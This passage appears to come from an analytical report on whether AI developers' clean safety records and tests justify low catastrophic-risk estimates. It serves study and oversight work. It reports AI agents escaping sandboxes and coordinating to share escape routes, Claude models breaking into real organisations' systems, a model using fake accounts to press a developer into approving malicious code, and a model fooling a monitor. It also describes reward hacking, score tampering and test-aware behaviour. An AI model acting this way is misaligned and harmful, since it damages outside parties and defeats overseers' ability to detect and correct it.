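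In July the isolation failed, and so did the first attempt at a repair. The alarm came a week after the agents had spread widely through Hugging Face's systems. The damage seems to have stayed small mainly because the agents were looking for the answers to a test. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Gradual deployment is supposed to let developers learn from small failures before large ones arrive. Here, someone saw the small failure in May, but the lesson did not reach the people who needed it in July.

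People often draw comfort from near misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes two experiments. In one, participants judged a manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or had a fault that did no harm only because of luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and far above the one whose mission failed. In the other experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had already come through storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the odds.

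Coming through a storm can be evidence of sturdiness when the odds are unknown. In the experiment the odds were known, so the earlier escapes should have changed nothing. Dillon and Tinsley, with Matthew Cronin, later found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss described as a disaster avoided, and more after one described as a disaster that almost happened. People have described July in both ways. "One big incident and none since" is the first kind of description, and Booth's hospital is the second. Whether a safeguard stopped the damage is a better guide than either description, and in July none did so before the agents had done most of what they set out to do.

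### What counts as a trial?

If a ChatGPT conversation contains ten messages on average, people were holding about 1.8 billion conversations a week in July 2025, or nearly 100 billion a year. If we count 100 billion conversations as trials without a particular harm, the rule of three puts the chance of that harm below 3 in 100 billion per conversation. This is a very tight limit for harms that arise within one conversation and that people would notice. A harm that occurred once in a million conversations would have occurred about 100,000 times.

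The same limit does much less to rule out a catastrophe. People will hold the next 100 billion conversations in about a year, and the record is compatible with an average of up to three catastrophes among them. Dividing the year into more trials lowers the limit for each trial but not for the whole year, because the number of trials rises in proportion.

The choice of trial matters most when a new model comes out. As with the software that driverless cars share, a flaw in a model's underlying network is present in every conversation with it, so each new model is one trial of that danger. The table compares three ways of counting, using round numbers for releases and generations. Its last column gives the highest risk that the record leaves plausible for the first billion conversations with a new model:

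| What counts as one trial | Clean trials | Ceiling per trial | Ceiling for a new model's first billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation | 100 billion | 3 in 100 billion | 3% |
| A major release by any leading developer | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| A main generation of one developer's models, at about one a year | 4 | 53% | 53% |

Counting by conversation treats the good behaviour of earlier models as evidence about a new one, which assumes that nothing important has changed. If we count by generation instead, there are only four earlier successes. Even four may be too many, since the models of 2023 could not have carried out the July attack whatever flaws they had. If only the latest generation is capable of causing a catastrophe, there has been one trial and the ceiling is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

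A model's conversations are still some evidence about that model. People ask very different things, so a flaw that ordinary questions could trigger would probably have come to light within weeks of release. But the conversations don't rule out a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, such as when the model has unusual access or a great deal of time.

Estimating the risk of deliberate misuse requires yet another count, of users who want to kill a large number of people and have the skill and equipment to act on a model's help. If one user in 100 million fits that description, there would be seven among 700 million users. If all seven have tried and failed, the chance of success for the next one could still be as high as 35%, and the billions of other conversations don't change that figure.

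Trials that look separate can also become linked. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and after that, when one discovered an escape route, the others could use it too.

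## How do AI developers argue from the absence of warning signs?

AI developers can see far more of what their models do than the public can, so a lack of warning signs could be stronger evidence when it comes from them. They test each model before release, monitor their own staff's use of it, and can look for problems too small to make the news. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used this kind of evidence to argue that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage.

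Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. Anthropic sets its threshold for a catastrophe at harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in California's law.

### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic was mainly worried about a coherent misaligned goal, meaning an aim of the model's own that it pursues across many situations while taking care that nobody finds out. Part of the case against such a goal came from experience:

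1. People had used earlier Claude models widely, including for work where a good deal was at stake.
2. If one of those models had been steadily pursuing a goal of its own, warning signs would probably have appeared.
3. None had appeared.
4. Anthropic's way of training models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Opus 4.6 closely resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability, so it very probably had no such goal either.

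Anthropic added that its tests before release had found no hidden goal, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide one from those tests. It did not think any of these claims was enough on its own.

It also stated the limits of the argument from experience. The argument cannot show in advance that all future Claude models will be safe, because it works only for a model that resembles one already in wide use and isn't much more capable. Even if two models are similar, someone could corrupt the second model's training data and change how it behaves. The argument is also weaker at ruling out bad behaviour that appears only in rare situations, since it depends on which situations the testers happened to try.

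The most difficult exception is a model that decides it cannot risk getting caught. It might do nothing suspicious for many months after release, so its good behaviour would not be evidence of good aims. Anthropic thought this very unlikely in the models of the time, because it expected to see cruder failures first.

In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, Anthropic (2026) still rated the risk very low, but higher than before. It reported that earlier versions of the model had, on rare occasions, actively obscured what they were doing. This roughly fits Anthropic's expectation that clumsy concealment would come before skilful concealment, although a developer can count only the attempts it catches.

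### How much is the developer's clean record worth?

The basic objection is that a deceptive, misaligned model might well have produced the same observations. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had raised it about an earlier Anthropic document, the system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) for Claude 4.

This is a question about the likelihood ratio. A model without hidden goals will almost certainly produce no signs of them, if false alarms are rare. So the ratio is simply the chance that a model *with* hidden goals would have produced no signs either. There are two ways that could happen. Let *h* be the chance that a misaligned model could hide completely, and *s* the chance that the developer would have noticed one that could not. The likelihood ratio for hidden goals against no hidden goals is then

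*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)

The following numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured *h* or *s*. Suppose someone begins by giving hidden goals a 10% chance and thinks the developer would notice 95% of misaligned models that could not hide:

| Chance that a misaligned model could hide (*h*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of hidden goals after a clean record | The same, if *s* were 100% |
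|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.069 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.24 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.525 | 5.5% | 5.3% |

If misaligned models cannot hide their misalignment, the clean record cuts the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 0.5%. If half of them can, it cuts the probability only to 5.5%. More users, more months and better monitoring all raise *s*, but the last column shows that raising *s* lowers the probability very little when *h* is large. With *h* at 20%, no clean record could bring the probability below about 2.2% without further evidence about the ability to hide.

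### The August report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states as Claim 1 that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose, for instance by working out a plan without any trace of it in the model's written reasoning. The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

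Claim 3.1 repeats the February argument. Anthropic had not seen severe misalignment across a broad range of situations in its earlier models, which it had trained in similar ways, so it argued that such misalignment was unlikely in Mythos 5 and Model 2. This argument depends on Claim 1, which in the table's terms is that *h* is small. If Claim 1 is wrong, the earlier models' clean record is weak evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities.

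Developers can test whether a model is bad at hiding by asking it to try. In a test from the February report, Opus 4.6 had to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one, and it succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. If attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is about 1 in 5,000, but a single attempt would still succeed nearly one time in five. Anthropic (2025) had drawn a similar distinction in a pilot report, which found strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable evasion and less about harms that could result from a one-off action. The one-off action is more worrying when a single event can outweigh everything before it.

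A model that was good at hiding might also fail such a test deliberately. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to hold back on mathematics and programming, because training had rewarded it for doing well at them, but found deliberate failure harder to rule out in tests of sabotage. Anthropic also tried to test whether the model could misbehave so rarely that the behaviour would never appear in testing but would appear somewhere in a large deployment. A clean record cannot exclude this kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic had no confidence in the test's result because it had not got the model to perform the task properly.

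The models' ordinary mistakes may be better evidence for Claim 1. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong or deleted files by accident, even on tasks Anthropic had trained it heavily for. A model that makes such mistakes would struggle to keep a secret through an enormous number of monitored conversations.

Anthropic could also estimate *s* by planting misaligned models and seeing whether its auditors found them. An automated audit caught 7 of 10 models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. It also rated all four models that had learned bad behaviour from flawed training as worse than normal ones. In another exercise, a person working with an AI agent found all three models trained to sabotage the company. These are decent results for models that do not hide well. Researchers worked hard to make the fault difficult to find in only one exercise. Human investigators found it, but the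 model was Claude Haiku 3.5, which is far weaker than the models covered in the August report.

Claim 3.1's other assumption, that training has stayed similar, is also less secure than it sounds. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that by spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, including ones that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Researchers then trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did nothing as bad in the same simulations, but the experiment shows that flaws in training can greatly change a model's behaviour.

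Mowshowitz points out that the August report's claims, taken at face value, would put the risk at "very low", the same rating as in February. Anthropic instead rated it "low" because it had become less sure of its own reasoning. In the system card for two later models, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI made a related argument when it released the full GPT-2, but people could run the earlier, smaller versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not watch for misuse, so *s* was probably low. Google DeepMind researchers relied almost entirely on something like Claim 1 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They tested whether models could get around oversight and reason about their own situation, and argued that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly incapable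 of causing severe harm through secret scheming. None of the models reached a worrying level. This argument does not depend on a clean record, but it no longer applies once a model passes the tests.

### Would Anthropic have seen it?

The incidents that lowered Anthropic's confidence also tested the second step of its argument, that warning signs would probably have appeared. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

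That search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It missed another set with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

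In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. The February report rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low. METR reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on the model and agreed with the rating, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That statement was accurate, since the break-in did not happen in public use. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in at the time, because the evidence went unnoticed in the transcripts for about seven months.

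Anthropic claims that it would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz asks "are you sure you would notice?", because Anthropic did not notice three real break-ins until events at another company prompted it to look.

Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of the agents its staff used, but said in August that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. This fault is fixable. Anthropic has since added monitors that can block an action before it happens, and in its tests they reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents.

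The search of 481 million transcripts is good evidence that Claude had not broken into hundreds of other companies unnoticed. The search found all four known incidents again, but at 95% confidence, that result is compatible with missing up to 53% of similar ones. The miss rate could be even higher, because Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search. The search also looked for signs of internet access, so it could not reveal a model that quietly distorted a research result inside the company, one of the sabotage risks described in the risk reports.

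Reading the model's reasoning did not always help either. Anthropic tested another set of new monitors, designed to read transcripts after the event, and they missed the most serious of the three incidents it had studied in depth. This happened because the monitor accepted the model's persuasive written claims that its surroundings were simulated. So a monitor can fail even when nobody has found any sign that the model was trying to deceive it.

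### Recklessness or hidden goals?

In all four incidents, an outside firm's test had internet access by mistake, although Claude had none according to its instructions. Anthropic found no evidence that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. One model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but repeat runs suggested that this was partly luck.

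This is mild evidence against hidden goals, because a model with aims of its own might have used open internet access to pursue them. But the incidents included only seven runs, and a model cautious enough to wait for a better chance would have produced the same transcripts.

They are much stronger evidence about how far to trust what a model writes. In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic accepted that Claude's own statements were not enough evidence for this explanation.

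Anthropic had changed its mind because of experiments on the worst case, in which Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. Researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the plan, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. It then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet.

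When researchers interrupted the model to ask whether it might be doing real harm, its answers acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. The figure was 27% when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic calls the effect small and found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. The result still bears directly on clean records, because the model's admissions depended partly on who it was told would read them.

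Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. Both are forms of misalignment that don't involve a secret goal. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

A developer could keep its record clean by classifying every incident as harmless. Anthropic came close to doing this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter to Congress blaming the break-ins on misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better. The September experiments were a better response because they could have supported the July explanation but did not.

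The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Deceiving an outsider is different from concealing something from Anthropic, but it shows that the model would deceive people to finish a task. The 9 runs, about one in five, also show that a behaviour can be common under particular conditions without anyone having noticed it in ordinary use.

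Newer Claude models behaved better in follow-up tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. Good results alone can't settle this, because either explanation could account for them. UK AISI had a similar problem with two earlier models. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but every model UK AISI tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so UK AISI did not treat the result as enough evidence of safety.

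On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported more incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune also covered, a small Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. These actions were far less serious than the break-ins, but they are another sign that misbehaviour could go unnoticed for weeks even when the model didn't hide it.

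### METR's October review

Anthropic's own doubts led it to raise its risk estimate from "very low" to "low". METR had more fundamental doubts, but its best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

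METR accepted the rating but rejected much of the argument for it. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This raises nostalgebraist's question again. If Anthropic would probably have written a similar report about more dangerous models, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the report should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

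METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made the monitoring look weaker than it does in that version. Readers who rely on the public version would therefore tend to overestimate *s*.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, without wider access to the company. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during that process. METR's separate investigation of the break-ins should be a better test of how much the company misses, because Anthropic agreed to give it access to transcripts and staff.

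METR's reason for calling the risk low is sturdier than Claim 3.1 because it depends less on whether anyone has noticed warning signs, but it will weaken as models become more capable, and may already be weakening. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research.

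## Can knowledge of how AI systems work make up for a short record?

A new bridge has no record of service, but people drive across it because engineers can explain why it will stand. They have tested samples of the steel, they know what lorries weigh, and they have used the same equations for thousands of other structures, so the records of those structures are evidence about the new bridge too. METR's main reason for rating the risk from Anthropic's models as low was a little like this, since it depended on what the models could do and not on how long they had behaved well.

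Taleb says that data without extreme events cannot rule out fat tails unless people understand the process very well, which leaves room for knowledge to make up for a short record. In some ways AI developers can understand their product better than bridge engineers can. Unlike people who study banks or wars, developers can read every number in a model, choose what it learns from, copy it, and run it again from the same starting point with one word changed.

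The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known version of this case in a late-2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They called AI systems "white boxes" because developers have full access to the insides, whereas people can only influence one another from outside. Training adjusts all of a model's weights, its internal numbers, towards the behaviour that developers want. On this view, training would tend to remove a secret plot, because the part of the network that stored it could be doing something useful instead. Byrnes (2023), who was much more pessimistic, says in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

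Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accepted that having the weights was a reason for hope but described a "huge gap" between having them and understanding them. A model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. An engineer who knew the position of every atom in a bridge but had no theory of materials would face a similar gap.

Since 2023, the evidence for the reply has come from separate findings about what a model cannot do, what its internals show, and what its training rewards.

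### What a model cannot do

A model that is unable to cause a particular harm will not cause it, whatever its aims. The best explanation of why GPT-2 never caused a catastrophe is that it couldn't have, and we don't need years of safe use to believe that. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) noted that developers were relying primarily on such "inability arguments". These arguments could in theory rest on an understanding of the system, but in practice developers rely on tests in which the model tries a task and fails.

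*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what the argument needs. A red team, whose members play the attacker, works out how a model or its users could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them. The team then designs stand-in tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans could also do. The model has to fail these tasks even after developers have trained it on them, because ordinary prompting may not bring out everything it can do. The argument also assumes that the model will gain no dangerous abilities while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the users and the model.

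The July breach of Hugging Face shows how one of these assumptions can fail. More than a thousand of OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries on a message board, and testing one agent alone would not have measured what they could do together.

A model can also become able to carry out a harmful plan faster than it improves at the individual steps. Suppose a plan has five steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. The whole plan then works about 8% of the time. If the success rate per step rises to 90%, the plan works about 59% of the time. A developer who tested only the whole plan would see the model go from failing nearly every time to succeeding more often than not.

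The UK AI Security Institute measured a rapid rise in the difficulty of the mathematics problems that AI models can solve when they are not allowed to write down any working. Its researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes.

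This matters because developers often rely on reading a model's written reasoning. With a limit of six minutes, a developer could argue that any elaborate plan would have to appear in the text, where a monitor might catch it, but many more plans could stay hidden with a limit of 40 minutes. Doing sums is different from plotting, and the minutes are only estimates of difficulty, but the higher limit still weakens the developer's argument. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They also found that recent models were better at avoiding detection in some simulated tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's own pre-release tests, so its findings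 cover models that had hardly any public record at the time.

Anthropic's safety researchers had begun to doubt the inability argument a year earlier. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. A month later, in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said the argument was "getting pretty dubious" for simple sabotage, because models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" when nobody was watching.

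When a model lacks most of the capabilities needed to cause a catastrophe, showing this is still the most convincing substitute for a long record, because the argument holds whatever the model's aims are. But it applies to only one model at a time, and each more capable release comes closer to having those capabilities.

### What a model's internals show

If a model has a hidden aim, something in its network must represent that aim. Interpretability researchers study the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, and try to work out what they stand for. If their methods would probably have revealed a hidden aim, and they find none, the model probably doesn't have one. As with the developer's clean record, the strength of this evidence depends on how often the search would miss a hidden aim.

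Planted faults can give an estimate, as they did for Anthropic's own auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from example conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

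An AI investigator, based on the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator always had ordinary conversation, and the researchers added one further tool at a time:

| Tool added to conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated safety audit | 30.9% |
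| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool did not use the model's internals. The five tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but they helped little or not at all in auditing models trained on example conversations.

A success rate of 58% is useful but not decisive. Someone who thought a hidden behaviour was 10% likely should lower that estimate to about 4.5% after such an audit finds nothing, ignoring false alarms. With conversation alone, the estimate falls only to 6.7%. Repeating the same audit adds less evidence than it seems to, because each method tends to miss particular behaviours. Conversation revealed a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only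 17 of 64. With the audit transcripts, the counts were 37 and 41, respectively.

A stronger investigator would probably do better. Some tools turned up relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use, so the poor results for internals are partly due to the investigator. In other respects the exercise was easier than a real audit, because the investigator knew there was something to find and someone had put it there on purpose. Success also depended heavily on how the model had acquired the behaviour. The best tool found it in up to 86.6% of runs when models had learned from documents, but its advantage largely disappeared when models had learned from conversations and then had the tougher training against confession. Nobody knows which group a model would resemble if it developed an aim of its own during ordinary training.

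Engineers trust a bridge because they understand the whole load-bearing structure. The leading interpretability teams no longer make that kind of understanding their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards more immediate problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, shifting its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

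One reason for the change was that models had begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools that read their internals more urgent. Lindsey also points to investigations of real incidents, where investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But explaining one incident afterwards is much easier than showing that a network contains no dangerous mechanism, and only the latter could substitute for a long record.

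### What training rewards

Developers choose which behaviour to reward in training, so they might be able to predict a model's behaviour from how they trained it. If training has consistently rewarded honesty, and a secret aim would have reduced the model's reward, the finished model should be honest.

Some recent experiments support this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Each agent worked on one fault. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the scores on safety tests to improve the method. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same tests,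 and their methods did worse.

The agents' best methods also worked on a test they had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained. A theory that can replace a long record must likewise predict correctly outside the cases that produced it. But the methods targeted faults that people had already described and could measure with public tests, so the result gives much less reason to expect success against a fault that nobody has identified.

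In another experiment, Anthropic trained models to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its own misalignment tests. The models then did better on that test but no better on separate audits. Anthropic warned that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, worked better, although this material looked nothing like the test.

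In December 2026 Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Part of the reason is that a reward depends on what a model does, and different aims can lead to the same actions. Suppose users press a button when an answer pleases them, and training rewards the model for each press. A model that wants to please users and a model that wants the button pressed will earn the same reward until the second can get the button pressed without pleasing anyone. Belrose and Pope are right that training shapes the whole network, but the reward provides no basis for favoring either aim while both produce identical answers.

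The cases that matter most for catastrophe are also the hardest to include in training. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a model really could go rogue and succeed. Developers can hardly train a model on those, so they have to train it on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour carries over. Bridge engineers extrapolate too, but they have equations that predict how steel behaves under loads it has never carried.

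Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but said he remained very worried about future ones. Anthropic's flawed training tasks are a further reason for caution about extrapolating from current models, because they show that developers do not always know what they are rewarding.

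### Models that recognise a test

Nearly all of this knowledge comes from tests, and models are getting better at telling when they are in one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

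Models can spot a test when asked, and they also consider the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 20% of the time early in its training and 80% by the end. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs of one test before release. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it hasn't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six models and could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six.

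Sonnet 4.5 also shows how a good result can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recalled in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the model had scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests. The model had recognised the tests, so the score did not show that Anthropic had solved alignment, although it had seemed to.

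Suppose a model passes 100 tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 3%. But suppose it recognised 80 of them as tests and would have passed those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 20 tests are then evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 14%. If it recognises every test of the kind that matters, none of its passes are evidence about real use.

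But recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies on both sides. In one, models that said they were in a test behaved much the same as models that didn't. Another found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. This was Anthropic's first explanation for its models' break-ins.

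The direction of the error is therefore uncertain, and that uncertainty alone weakens a safety argument. One outside evaluator refused to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Access to a model's internals can partly make up for a short record. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is probably the best current example of what Belrose and Pope had in mind, since nobody can adjust a human suspect in this way. But the researchers knew what behaviour they had trained into the model. A developer who doesn't know how a model behaves outside tests can't check whether the adjusted behaviour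 matches it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a very good theory leaves some risk that the theory is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. What the report has really estimated is the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

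P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the disaster has a chance of one in 1,000. The second term is then 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the report's figure, and it makes up almost the whole risk. Changing the inputs shows which of them matter:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
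|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 90 million |

Checking the argument more carefully helps, and so does any evidence that things would probably be fine even if the argument were wrong. A long record without catastrophe can be such evidence, since it doesn't depend on any theory being right. Nothing is gained by making the theory's own estimate of the risk a thousand times smaller. Theory and a long record therefore work best together, and a short record is most damaging when the theory is wrong.

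A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious people also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the way the deck would twist.

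When the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. This answers the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than stated. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, so it is no more suspect than *not* dropping it. This answer doesn't apply to AI, because people can describe how a very capable system might do enormous harm.

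### The collider and its cosmic rays

Physicists have made a safety case that combines theory with a long record. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had no record when it started up in 2008, and it revived the Brookhaven fear of a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) again appealed to cosmic rays, some of which have struck the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than the collider would reach. Cosmic rays also strike the Sun, white dwarfs and neutron stars without destroying them.

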